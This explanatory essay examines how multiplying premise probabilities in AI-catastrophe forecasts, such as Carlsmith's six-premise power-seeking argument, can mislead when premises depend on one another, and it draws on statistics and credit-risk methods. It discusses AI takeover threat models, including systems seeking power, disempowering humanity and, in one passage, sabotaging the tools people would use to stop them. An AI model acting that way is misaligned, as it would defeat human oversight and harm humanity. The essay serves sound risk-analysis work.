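# Dependence between AI risk premises in ordinary worlds and in catastrophe worlds

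## Multiplied estimates of AI catastrophe and what they assume

Most writers use "AI catastrophe" to mean an event in which AI systems that people no longer control permanently ruin humanity's prospects, either by killing everyone or by taking away people's power over their own future. This has never happened, so forecasters can't estimate its probability from past cases. Instead, they often list premises, which are statements that must all be true for a catastrophe to happen by a given route. They then give each premise a probability and multiply the probabilities. The product is called a multiplied estimate.

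Splitting the question into premises makes disagreements easier to find, because two people whose totals differ by a factor of ten can compare their estimates for each premise. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide for a general audience from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, also breaks the case for concern into five core claims, the first being that humans will likely build advanced AI systems with long-term goals. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier premises are true, and the truth of one premise about the future of AI may well change the probability of another.

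### Carlsmith's six premises

The usual worked example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, who first made the report public in April 2021. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world (such as scientific research, hacking and military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith asks how likely these systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation.

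The table gives his premises in shortened form, with labels from David Thorstad's critique of the argument, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Each probability in the third column is conditional on all the premises above it. The last column is the running product.

| Premise | What must be true by 2070 | Probability, given all earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
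|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, yet still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
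| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's reasons for the numbers show what he was picturing. He put 20% on Incentives being false mainly because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the work that seems to call for a planning agent. On Alignment Difficulty, he expected full alignment to be very hard, but he was unsure how often a dangerous system would still look attractive to deploy, since testing should expose many problems and decision-makers would have their own reasons to avoid a disaster. He gave Power-Seeking only 65%, partly because he expected a good number of warning shots, meaning visible and limited failures that could prompt people to act before a larger one. For Disempowerment, he stressed that a trillion dollars of damage,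 which he equated to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far from the end of human control. He admitted he had thought little about the last premise.

He asked readers to treat all of this as tentative. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and when he used high-end values for every premise, the product reached about 40%.

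The 5% is also no longer his current estimate. He raised it to more than 10% in a May 2022 note. Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, repeated that figure as the chance that he would live to see humanity permanently disempowered. In late 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. That figure has no end date and no breakdown into premises, so it cannot be compared directly with the original. The 2021 numbers remain the useful ones for studying the method because every step from premise to total is visible.

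### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability that B is true on the supposition that A is true. It equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability that A is:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Suppose that on any winter day a village has a 10% chance of a blocked road and a 10% chance of a power cut. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both on the same day would be 10% × 10%, or 1%. But storms cause both, and the power fails on half the days when the road is blocked, so the chance of both is 10% × 50%, or 5%. Both calculations multiply two probabilities. The second is correct because it uses the chance of a power cut on days when the road is blocked, which already includes the effect of storms.

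Rearranging the definition and applying it repeatedly gives the chain rule, which for six premises is:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

This is an identity, so it holds in any order and however strongly the premises depend on one another, although the individual factors change with the order. Carlsmith made every premise after the first conditional on all the earlier ones, so if his conditional probabilities are correct, the product is too. Anyone who objects to his estimate because "you can't multiply probabilities that aren't independent" has misread it.

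If the factors are instead unconditional, with each premise assessed on its own, the product P(1) × P(2) × … × P(6) equals the probability of all six only if the premises are independent or errors in different factors happen to cancel. Independence means that the truth of some premises leaves the probability of the others unchanged. Premises like Carlsmith's cannot be independent, because the later ones presuppose the earlier ones. Power-seeking by AI systems, for example, cannot grow into the disempowerment of humanity unless it occurs. Suppose that each premise could be true only when all those before it were. The unconditional probabilities would then be the figures in the last column of the table, and multiplying them would give about 0.003% instead of the correct 5%, because each factor would include doubts already counted in earlier factors.

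Thorstad restates the six premises as unconditional claims and notes the change in a footnote. This doesn't affect his analysis, which examines the arguments for the premises and doesn't multiply probabilities. However, a reader who assigned a probability to each of his restated claims and multiplied them would be doing a different calculation from Carlsmith's. Thorstad's critique also gives a concrete reason to expect the premises to be positively correlated. The leading arguments for Alignment Difficulty and for Power-Seeking both rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that power is useful for so many goals that agents of many kinds will pursue it. Someone who comes to doubt that thesis should lower both probabilities.

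So the live question about Carlsmith's 5% is whether the numbers he labelled conditional really are. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* contains some evidence that he did condition. He wrote that the probability of Power-Seeking "goes up a lot" once one assumes Incentives and Alignment Difficulty. And in an appendix, where he redid the argument with three premises and left Incentives out, he gave Alignment Difficulty 35% in place of 40%, explaining that without strong incentives fewer misaligned systems would be attractive enough to deploy. The gap looks small, but one can work out what it implies. If Alignment Difficulty has a 40% chance in the 80% of cases where incentives are strong, and 35% overall, then its chance where incentives are weak must be about 15%. In Carlsmith's own numbers, then, these two premises are far from independent. (Both figures are round, so the 15% is rough.)

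Still, he noted that people may be biased toward treating the premises as "less correlated than they are", because they may find it hard to imagine updating on the truth of earlier ones. He also experimented with a simulation that drew each premise's probability from a range, and he warned that such sampling misses some kinds of correlation. The label "given premises 1 to 3" shows that an estimate was meant to be conditional, but not whether the person who wrote down 65% had actually pictured what else would be true if those premises held.

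Carlsmith raised two worries besides dependence. One is that a longer list of premises may lower the total because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, which is part of what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. He answered that a very short list can hide how many things have to go wrong. The other is that disaster could happen even if some premise is false, for instance if someone builds dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity with no strong incentive to do so. The product leaves out such routes even when every probability is conditioned perfectly, so he treated it as a lower bound and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two.

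### Ordinary, dangerous and catastrophe worlds

We can think of probability as weight spread over possible worlds, where a world is one complete way the future could go, given what we know now. The probability of a premise is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true, and the probability of catastrophe by a given route is the total weight of the worlds in which all of that route's premises are true.

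In ordinary worlds, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) is manageable, progress is gradual, and developers race one another only mildly. A world is dangerous if alignment is hard, progress is fast, or racing is intense, even if no catastrophe follows. In catastrophe worlds, every premise is true. No sharp line separates manageable from hard or gradual from fast, so two forecasters may classify the same future differently, but most people who think about the subject have roughly this division in mind.

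Overall probabilities are averages across such groups of worlds. Carlsmith's 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* gives the example of a forecaster who doesn't know whether a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". The overall probability of doom is the probability of doom if GPT-6 is scary smart, times the chance that it is, plus the probability of doom if it isn't, times the chance that it isn't. In the example the total is 42%, and the forecaster sees an 80% chance of becoming more worried once the model appears. Conditional probabilities of 50% if the model is scary smart and 10% if not would produce that total.

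Supposing that a premise is true changes the weights in this kind of average. If Alignment Difficulty is more often true in dangerous worlds, supposing it true shifts weight towards those worlds, and the probability of Power-Seeking has to be averaged again with the new weights. Even a careful forecaster can miss this. When asked how likely Power-Seeking is if the first three premises hold, the forecaster may picture a familiar future, add the three premises, and leave everything else unchanged, including the pace of progress and the relations between companies. The forecaster would then be labelling as "conditional" an estimate for an ordinary world with three facts changed.

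Every premise is true in every catastrophe world by definition, so the premises do not vary across those worlds, and looking at them alone cannot show how the premises depend on one another. The informative comparisons are among dangerous worlds, only some of which end in catastrophe, and between dangerous worlds and ordinary ones.

### Dependence is different from agreement among forecasters

People who describe premises as correlated often conflate two things, either of which can exist without the other. Dependence across worlds is about one person's beliefs, specifically how much more likely they would consider one premise if another turned out to be true. Agreement or correlation across forecasters is about a group, for example whether those who give a high number to one premise tend to give high numbers to the rest.

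The correlation between different forecasters' estimates for two premises does not show whether each forecaster thinks the premises are dependent. Suppose an optimist gives each premise 20%, a pessimist gives each 80%, and both regard the premises as independent. Their estimates are perfectly correlated across the two people, but given their belief in independence, each is right to multiply, getting 4% and 64%. Now suppose two forecasters both give each premise 50% and think the premises are either both true or both false. A survey would find no correlation because their estimates are identical, but they should give 50% to both premises being true, twice what multiplying would give.

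Someone who thinks the optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right, and has no other view, should give each premise a probability of 50% and both together 34%, the average of the optimist's 4% and the pessimist's 64%. For this person the premises are dependent, because learning that one is true is a reason to trust the pessimist more. But this dependence comes from not knowing whom to believe, and it is not evidence that one premise makes the other more likely in the world.

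### The argument in steps

The case against multiplying probabilities that people formed by thinking about ordinary worlds can be put in four steps.

1. In ordinary worlds the premises look nearly independent.
2. Catastrophe happens mostly in dangerous worlds.
3. The dependence between premises in dangerous worlds can differ from the dependence in ordinary ones.
4. So near-independence in ordinary worlds does not justify multiplying the premises' separate probabilities to get the probability of catastrophe.

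Step 1 is a claim about AI and about how people picture it, and it has some plausibility. How useful planning agents are to businesses seems like a separate question from how well engineers can control what a trained system aims at. The last premise is even less connected to the others. Thorstad points out that one can reject it on purely ethical grounds, for example by holding that a future without humans would not be worse. Such a doubt has nothing to do with how fast AI improves. But premises that presuppose one another are not independent, so step 1 can at most be true of what each premise adds to those before it. Even there, Carlsmith's 40% and 15% for Alignment Difficulty suggest that "nearly independent" may be too strong.

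Step 2 is also a claim about AI, though it is close to true by definition, because Alignment Difficulty is itself a premise and hard alignment is one of the marks of a dangerous world. But the step still has content, because Carlsmith's premise says only that safe systems are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones. That could be true in a world where safety is difficult but achievable, progress is slow and nobody is racing. How much of the risk lies in such worlds is an open factual question.

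Because step 3 uses the word "can", it is only a mathematical claim. The rules of probability allow two premises to be independent in one group of worlds and tightly linked in another. Whether these particular premises behave that way is a further claim about AI, which needs evidence about mechanisms. The link could also lower the estimate. A trillion-dollar failure would satisfy Power-Seeking, but it might also frighten governments into a response that makes Disempowerment less likely.

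Step 4 follows logically from step 3. Step 2 makes it matter in practice, because a mistake about dangerous worlds would matter little if hardly any of the risk lay there. The argument applies only to estimates that multiply unconditional probabilities, or probabilities that are labelled conditional but aren't. An estimate built from correct conditional probabilities already includes any dependence between the premises, in every kind of world, so the argument gives no reason to change it.

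## How a few dangerous worlds make independent-looking premises true together

Six premises can be independent in ordinary worlds, independent in dangerous worlds, and strongly dependent overall. This happens whenever each premise is more likely in dangerous worlds than in ordinary ones. Someone who doesn't know which kind of world they are in should then raise their probability of a dangerous world when they learn that one premise is true, and therefore also raise their probability of the other premises.

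### The 5% example

Suppose dangerous worlds have 5% of the total probability and ordinary worlds have the other 95%. A route to catastrophe depends on six premises. Each premise has a 90% chance of being true in a dangerous world and a 20% chance in an ordinary one, and the premises are independent within each type of world. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of AI risk.

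The overall probability of any one premise is its average across the two groups:

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235

A forecaster who assessed the premises one at a time, and did it perfectly, would give each of them 23.5%. Multiplying six of these gives 0.235⁶, or about 0.017%, which is roughly 1 in 6,000. To get the true probability, one has to multiply inside each group and only then combine the results:

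0.05 × 0.9⁶ + 0.95 × 0.2⁶ = 0.02657 + 0.00006 ≈ 0.0266

The probability that all the premises are true together is about 2.7%, or 1 in 38, which is 158 times the multiplied estimate. Dangerous worlds are only 5% of all worlds but 99.8% of catastrophe worlds. The forecaster's six inputs were all correct, so more research on any single premise would not have corrected the estimate.

The table builds the same example up one premise at a time.

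| Number of premises true | Multiplied averages | True joint probability | True figure ÷ multiplied figure | Chance that the world is dangerous, given those premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% | 23.5% | 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 7.9% | 1.4 | 52% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 4.4% | 3.4 | 83% |
| 4 | 0.30% | 3.4% | 11 | 96% |
| 5 | 0.072% | 3.0% | 42 | 99% |
| 6 | 0.017% | 2.7% | 158 | 99.8% |

The last column explains the others. One true premise raises the chance that the world is dangerous from 5% to 19%, and after three the forecaster should be fairly sure of it. As that chance rises, so does the probability of the next premise. The correct conditional probabilities are 23.5%, 33%, 56%, 78%, 87% and 89%, and their product is the true 2.7%. The chain rule therefore works if the forecaster raises the later numbers this steeply. A forecaster who wrote 23.5% for "premise 5, given premises 1 to 4" would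 be too low by a factor of nearly four on that line alone.

The dependence is also hard to see. Across all worlds, the correlation between any two premises is only about 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always agree. Most researchers would call that weak. Inside ordinary worlds the correlation is exactly zero, so even unlimited evidence from those worlds would show no dependence. Pairwise correlation is a poor guide to how often six things happen together, or to how often quantities are extreme together, which measures of tail dependence are designed to capture.

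The factor of 158 depends partly on the chosen numbers. With probabilities of 90% in dangerous worlds and 20% elsewhere, the ratio peaks when dangerous worlds have about 6% of the weight, so 5% is close to the maximum. The ratio drops to roughly 70 if they have 1% or 20%. The 90% affects the ratio more than the weight does. If each premise had only a 50% chance in dangerous worlds, the probability that all of them are true would be about 0.08%, between eight and nine times the result of multiplying their separate probabilities. The gap is very large only when dangerous worlds are uncommon and every premise is several times as likely in them as elsewhere.

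### Multiplying within groups and then averaging

The calculation works for any number of groups. If group g has weight w(g), and the premises are independent within each group, then

P(all premises) = sum over groups of w(g) × P(1 | g) × P(2 | g) × … × P(6 | g)

The multiplied estimate reverses these two operations, averaging each premise's probability over the groups and then multiplying the averages. The order makes no difference if only one premise's probability varies between groups, but it makes a large difference if they all vary in the same direction.

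This is laborious in practice. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, and the notes from a workshop on that model list the kinds of world to consider before estimating the chance of large-scale damage from misaligned systems. In some, developers have already deployed well-aligned systems and use them for defence, or warning shots have led to a strong response. In others, a misaligned system improves too fast for anyone to respond, or progress is slow but every system is misaligned. The workshop's organiser concluded that one has to estimate the chance of damage in each world, weight each estimate by that world's probability, and add the results, which made an overall answer hard to reach. A forecaster might therefore picture just one of these worlds and give the estimate for that one.

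Independence within the groups can also fail. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) split the probability of an existential outcome that follows an AI-caused civilisational catastrophe into the probability of the catastrophe and the probability that humanity then fails to avoid permanent loss. Multiplying these two doesn't require independence, because the second is conditional on the first. But they don't multiply the separate chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment, even given the catastrophe, because the three outcomes overlap and share causes. They make a similar point about safeguards, which may look separate but all rely on the same communications network or institution. In that case, their number is a poor guide to safety.

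### The covariance identity

The size of the error has an exact expression. For any two quantities x and y that vary across worlds,

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here x is the probability of one premise within a world's group, y is the probability of another premise within the same group, and E means the average across worlds, weighted by probability. The covariance, cov(x, y), is positive when x and y tend to be above their averages in the same worlds, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. If the premises are independent within groups, E[xy] is the true probability of both, E[x]E[y] is the estimate from multiplying their overall probabilities, and the covariance is the difference. In the 5% example, E[xy] is 0.0785, E[x]E[y] is 0.0552 and the covariance is 0.0233.

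With two groups the covariance has a simple form. If dangerous worlds have weight w, and both premises have probability a in them and b elsewhere, it equals

w(1 − w)(a − b)²

This is zero when a equals b, and also when w is 0 or 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* points out, a shared cause produces a correlation only if it might or might not be present. Its example is the existence of atoms, which can't make two events correlated because atoms are always there. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who was certain that alignment is hard could not count hard alignment as a source of dependence, because its effect would already be included in each premise's probability.

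*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* uses the identity for a related purpose. The model replaces each single probability with a range, based on how much expert reviewers of Carlsmith's report disagreed, and multiplies draws from those ranges. Widening the ranges lowers the median result but leaves the average almost unchanged. According to the identity, that stability depends on zero covariance. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* concedes that the real covariances are probably not zero, although the model treats the inputs as independent. If they are positive overall, widening the ranges should raise the average. (The covariance in this model comes from not knowing which reviewers to trust, whereas in the 5% example it comes from not knowing which world is real.)

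For three premises one can apply the identity again, treating the first two as a single quantity:

E[xyz] = E[xy]E[z] + cov(xy, z)

In the example this is 0.0184 + 0.0256, so the covariance term is now more than half of the total. Every further premise increases the ratio of the true probability to the multiplied estimate. Once the premises already assumed true have made it nearly certain that the world is dangerous, one more premise multiplies the true probability by about 0.9 but the multiplied estimate by only 0.235. The ratio therefore grows almost fourfold each time, and with ten premises it would be about 34,000.

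Rarer premises widen the gap too, if the correlation stays the same. For two premises that each have probability p and correlation r, the true joint probability is larger than the multiplied one by a factor of

1 + r(1 − p)/p

With a correlation r of 0.13, two premises that each have a 50% chance are both true 1.13 times as often as they would be if independent. The factor rises to 2.2 when each has a 10% chance and to about 14 at 1%. A correlation that hardly matters at 50% can therefore account for most of the joint probability when the premises are unlikely.

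The ratio of the true probability to the multiplied estimate depends both on how rare dangerous worlds are and on how many times more likely each premise is in them than in ordinary worlds. Halving both probabilities in the 5% example, to 45% and 10%, leaves the ratio at 158 but lowers the correlation to about 0.06. If each premise keeps its 90% chance in dangerous worlds but has only a 5% chance in ordinary ones, the multiplied estimate falls sharply while the true probability of catastrophe stays close to 2.7%, so the ratio rises to about 42,000.

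### Level shifts and direct coupling

The 5% example is a pure level shift, meaning that the common cause raises the probability of every premise but the premises are not otherwise connected. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach illustrated this pattern in *The Direction of Time* (1956) with a theatre troupe. The leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on other nights, so each is ill 17% of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent gives a 2.9% chance that both are ill, but the true figure is 7.3%.

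Someone who knows whether the food was tainted learns nothing about one actor from hearing that the other is ill. Reichenbach described this by saying that the cause "screens off" one effect from the other. Inferring the cause from the illnesses is less certain, because on about 12% of the nights when both actors are ill, the food was fine and they fell ill by coincidence. Six true premises are much stronger evidence of a common cause than two illnesses, which is why fewer than 1% of the catastrophe worlds in the 5% example are ordinary.

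With direct coupling, unlike a pure level shift, a forecaster who already knows that the world is dangerous would still have to revise the probability of one premise on learning whether another is true. Suppose two premises each have a 90% chance of being true in dangerous worlds. Under a pure level shift, both are true in 81% of those worlds. If instead the second premise has a 95% chance when the first is true and a 45% chance when it is false, its overall chance in dangerous worlds is still 90%, but both premises are true in 85.5% of them.

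The claim that "hard alignment couples the premises" can mean two things. The first is that hard alignment makes AI systems more likely to behave dangerously and people less likely to regain control, but the two are independent given how hard alignment is. The second is that dangerous behaviour itself makes recovery less likely, even among worlds where alignment is equally hard, for instance because the systems sabotage the tools people would use to stop them. If only the first effect is present, a forecaster can group worlds by how hard alignment is and multiply the premises' probabilities within each group. If the second is present, the forecaster also needs conditional probabilities within each group.

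In the 5% example, direct coupling could raise the total from 2.7% to at most 4.5%. This would happen if all six premises were true or false together in dangerous worlds, because they would then all be true in 90% of those worlds instead of 53%. Coupling could also lower the total if the premises tended to be false in different dangerous worlds. Since each is false in 10% of dangerous worlds, at least one is false in at most 60% of them, so all six are true in at least 40% and the total is at least about 2.0%. The range from 2.0% to 4.5% is narrow compared with the increase from 0.017% to 2.7% that the level shift produces, because each premise already has a 90% chance of being true in dangerous worlds. Direct coupling would matter much more if each had a 50% chance, since all six would then be true in 1.6% of dangerous worlds if they were independent and in 50% if they were perfectly coupled.

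The distinction also depends on which causes the forecaster has listed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when two effects have more than one common cause, knowing one cause does not remove the dependence that comes from another. Suppose that developers race intensely in half of the dangerous worlds, where every premise is certain, and mildly in the other half, where each has an 80% chance. The average is still 90%, but all six are now true in 63% of dangerous worlds. To a forecaster who had noticed only that alignment is hard, the premises would seem to make one another true, although the extra dependence is just a second level shift, caused by the racing. Philosophers disagree about whether finding every common cause would always remove the dependence. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process works 80% of the time and releases a pollutant whenever it makes its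 chemical. Once the process has started, each product has an 80% chance of appearing, but the chance of both is also 80%, rather than the 64% expected if they were independent. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists.

Credit-risk research shows how hard it is to tell a level shift from direct coupling, even with good data. Companies tend to default in clusters. A recession could be raising every company's risk, or each failure could be dragging down its suppliers and lenders. Mori (2026), in *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts*, tested both explanations on yearly defaults among companies rated by Moody's from 1920 to 2023. Alone, a model with a shared economic factor fitted better than either of two contagion models. Mori then let the underlying risk vary from year to year and tested whether adding contagion improved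 the fit. A form of contagion that strengthens with each initial default improved it substantially for rated companies as a whole and for the riskier ones, but hardly at all for the safest. A form that reaches full strength after a single default added nothing for companies as a whole. Changes in yearly conditions still explained most of the variation, and contagion mainly improved the model's description of the worst years.

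*Modeling portfolio loss distribution under infectious defaults and immunization* (2025) cites strong evidence of contagion beyond what observable and hidden shared factors can explain, while *Model risk on credit risk* (Molins and Vives, 2015) mentions work that finds shared factors sufficient. Molins and Vives also show why it may never be possible to tell from total losses alone which explanation is right. In one of their models, a central borrower, such as a large bank, affects many others that have no links among themselves. The losses from this contagion look exactly like those from an economy that switches between a good state and a bad one.

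Molins and Vives describe another source of clustering, which they call the "Enron effect". When the energy company Enron was found to have falsified its accounts, analysts raised their estimates of default risk for companies that had no dealings with it, because those companies might have been doing the same. Enron's fraud revealed a weakness that other companies might already have shared, but did not cause it, so this is a level shift that nobody could see until the first failure. In AI, the counterpart would be one developer's failure revealing that a training method used by every developer does not work. Observers could easily mistake that for one failure causing the next.

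Researchers can use a century of default data to argue about how well rival models fit. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such record, so they have to reason about mechanisms to choose between level shift and direct coupling.

### What catastrophe worlds can and cannot show

Since every premise is true in every catastrophe world, nobody can measure the dependence between premises there. The covariance of any two premises is 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, and their correlation is undefined because it divides the covariance by a measure of how much the premises vary, which is also 0.

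Very different assumptions about the premises can therefore produce identical catastrophe worlds. Six independent premises with a 54.6% chance each would give the same 2.7% total as the 5% example. In both cases, someone shown only the catastrophe worlds would see six true premises every time. That person could still learn how often other conditions were present, for example that 99.8% of these worlds were dangerous.

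A different problem appears when an outcome has several possible causes. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose that 10% of people have an ear infection, 10% have a throat infection, and the two are unrelated. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have both, 90 have only an ear infection, and 90 have only a throat infection. If those 190 people, and nobody else, go to the clinic, 10 of the 100 patients with an ear infection also have a throat infection. All 90 patients without an ear infection have a throat infection, since otherwise they would not be there. The two conditions are therefore negatively correlated among patients, even though they are unrelated in the whole population.

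This is Berkson's paradox, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital data in 1946. Statisticians call the shared effect, here the clinic visit, a collider, and they call the distortion collider bias. It can lead to false causal claims. In a teaching example from *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, students who look only at patients of a rheumatology clinic conclude that gout might protect against rheumatoid arthritis, while classmates who use records from all patients find no association.

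The paradox matters for AI because catastrophe can happen in more than one way. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* allows that it could happen even if some of the six premises are false. In a collection of AI catastrophe scenarios that isn't limited to one route, which premises are true will vary from one scenario to the next. Any associations between the premises will be partly due to selecting only scenarios that end in catastrophe.

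The distortion need not be negative. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, set out an exact rule for its size in terms of the odds ratio. For two conditions such as hard alignment and intense racing, this is the odds of hard alignment where racing is intense, divided by the odds where it is mild, so 1 means no association. Selecting only the worlds with a given outcome multiplies the odds ratio by

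P(outcome | both) × P(outcome | neither) / [P(outcome | only the first) × P(outcome | only the second)]

Suppose hard alignment and intense racing are independent across all worlds. The table applies the rule to three invented ways they could combine to cause a catastrophe by any route.

| How the conditions combine | Chance of catastrophe with neither | With only one | With both | Odds ratio among worlds with a catastrophe |
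|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is nearly enough | 1% | 20% | 25% | 0.06 |
| Each multiplies the chance by five | 1% | 5% | 25% | 1 |
| Only the two together raise the chance | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25 |

If either hard alignment or racing is nearly enough to cause a catastrophe, the two look like substitutes among catastrophe worlds, as the infections did at the clinic. They look tightly linked if catastrophe requires both. Neither pattern is evidence about whether hard alignment makes racing more likely, and this example assumes that it does not.

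In medical research this bias is often small. *Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024) calculates upper limits on the distortion for one common type of study, using 256 combinations of links that raised risk by a factor of 1 to 4. The limits ranged from no distortion to a factor of 5.2, and the paper notes that the bias can sometimes reverse an association. We have less reason to expect a small effect when selecting on catastrophe, because the selection is so severe. In the 5% example, a dangerous world is about 8,300 times as likely as an ordinary one to end with all six premises true.

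## Why evidence from ordinary worlds cannot measure dependence in dangerous ones

With no past catastrophes to study, a forecaster can at best measure dependence in ordinary worlds. Those measurements cannot establish the dependence in dangerous worlds, because two descriptions of the future can match exactly in ordinary worlds and still differ completely in dangerous ones.

Suppose we rank all worlds by how hard alignment is and again by how intensely developers race, and the two ranks are unrelated among worlds below the 95th percentile in both. Above that point, the ranks might still be unrelated, or the 5% of worlds with the hardest alignment might also be the 5% with the most intense racing. We could not distinguish these two cases by studying only worlds below the 95th percentile in both rankings, no matter how many we studied. Yet the chance that a world is in the top 5% for racing,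 given that it is in the top 5% for alignment difficulty, is 5% in the first case and 100% in the second.

### Copulas and tail dependence

Analysts of market crashes and loan defaults face the same problem. One of their main tools is the copula, which they took from probability theory. It describes how quantities depend on one another and leaves out how each behaves separately. To find it, one replaces each quantity with its rank, the fraction of worlds in which it is lower. If U and V are the ranks of two quantities, their copula is

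C(u, v) = P(U ≤ u and V ≤ v)

If the quantities are independent, C(u, v) = u × v. If they always have the same rank, C(u, v) is the smaller of u and v.

A correlation reduces this whole function to one number. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann explain in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2002) that correlation is a natural measure of dependence for quantities that follow a multivariate normal or other elliptical distribution, but that risk managers need to understand dependence more broadly. Even within the elliptical family, two copulas with the same correlation can behave very differently at the extremes.

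The tail dependence coefficient measures that behaviour. Frahm and colleagues (2005), in *Estimating the tail dependence coefficient*, call it a common measure of tail dependence. For high values it is

λ = the limit, as q approaches 1, of P(V > q | U > q)

The tail dependence coefficient is the chance that one quantity is extreme given that the other is, in the limit as the definition of "extreme" becomes stricter. The Gaussian copula, the dependence pattern of the multivariate normal distribution, has a coefficient of 0 for every correlation below 1. Even at a correlation of 0.9, when one quantity is sufficiently extreme, the other almost never is.

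A t copula arises when one multiplies several normal quantities by the same random factor, which is occasionally large. Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, suggest that a shared factor of this kind could represent a shock to every borrower, such as a change in liquidity across the banking system. A setting called the degrees of freedom, ν, controls how often the factor is large, and a lower ν makes large values more common. With correlation ρ, the coefficient is

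λ = 2 × T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

where T is the cumulative distribution function of a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. When ν is 4, the coefficient is about 0.08 at zero correlation and 0.25 at a correlation of 0.5. So quantities can be completely uncorrelated and still be extreme together. (At zero correlation this copula also makes it equally likely that one quantity is extremely high while the other is extremely low, so it is not a realistic model of AI risk.)

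The table compares the two copulas at a correlation of 0.5. Each figure is the chance that one quantity is extreme, given that the other is.

| Meaning of "extreme" | Gaussian copula | t copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Top 20% | 44% | 46% |
| Top 5% | 24% | 34% |
| Top 1% | 13% | 29% |
| Top 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

At the top 20%, the two are almost impossible to tell apart. At the top 5%, a researcher would need about 80 extreme cases, and so about 1,600 independent observations, to distinguish them with reasonable confidence. Some estimation methods that Frahm and colleagues survey avoid this difficulty by assuming a particular family of copulas. Ordinary observations can then help to estimate the tail, but only because the assumed family links the tail to the rest of the distribution.

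### Bounds that hold whatever the dependence

Some limits on the joint probability need no assumption about dependence. For n premises with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the Fréchet bounds are

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

The upper bound holds because the chance that all the premises are true cannot exceed the chance that the least likely one is true. The lower bound holds because the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false.

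If six premises each have a 90% chance in dangerous worlds, the chance that all six hold there is between 40% and 90%, the same limits as for direct coupling in the 5% example. If each has a 50% chance, the range is 0% to 50%, so a forecaster needs to know much more about dependence.

Checking the premises two at a time doesn't solve this. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) studies how often yes-or-no events can happen together when every pair of them is independent. Suppose six premises each have the 23.5% overall probability used in the 5% example. Even if every pair is independent, all six could be true with a probability of up to 4.2%, about 250 times the 0.017% that multiplying gives. That maximum requires exactly one premise to be true in 76% of worlds, exactly two in 20%, and all six in the rest. There is no reason to expect AI premises to follow such a contrived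 pattern, but it shows that independence between pairs doesn't justify multiplying all six probabilities.

Knowing the correlation between pairs of premises doesn't determine the probability that all of them are true either. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro, 2019) describes every possible joint distribution for a group of interchangeable borrowers with a given default probability and correlation. If we do the same calculation for six premises, each with a 23.5% chance of being true, and use the correlation of 0.13 from the 5% example, the probability that all six are true can be anything from 0% to 7.7%. If we also assume that the dependence is purely a level shift of the same size for every premise, the range is still 0.1% to 3.8%.

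Evidence from credit risk is more encouraging. Frey and McNeil compared four common shared-factor models with the same default probability and default correlation, and found that they diverged only beyond about the 99th percentile. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) likewise finds that probability and correlation matter most outside the extreme percentile. The choice of model therefore matters less to a bank planning for a moderately bad year.

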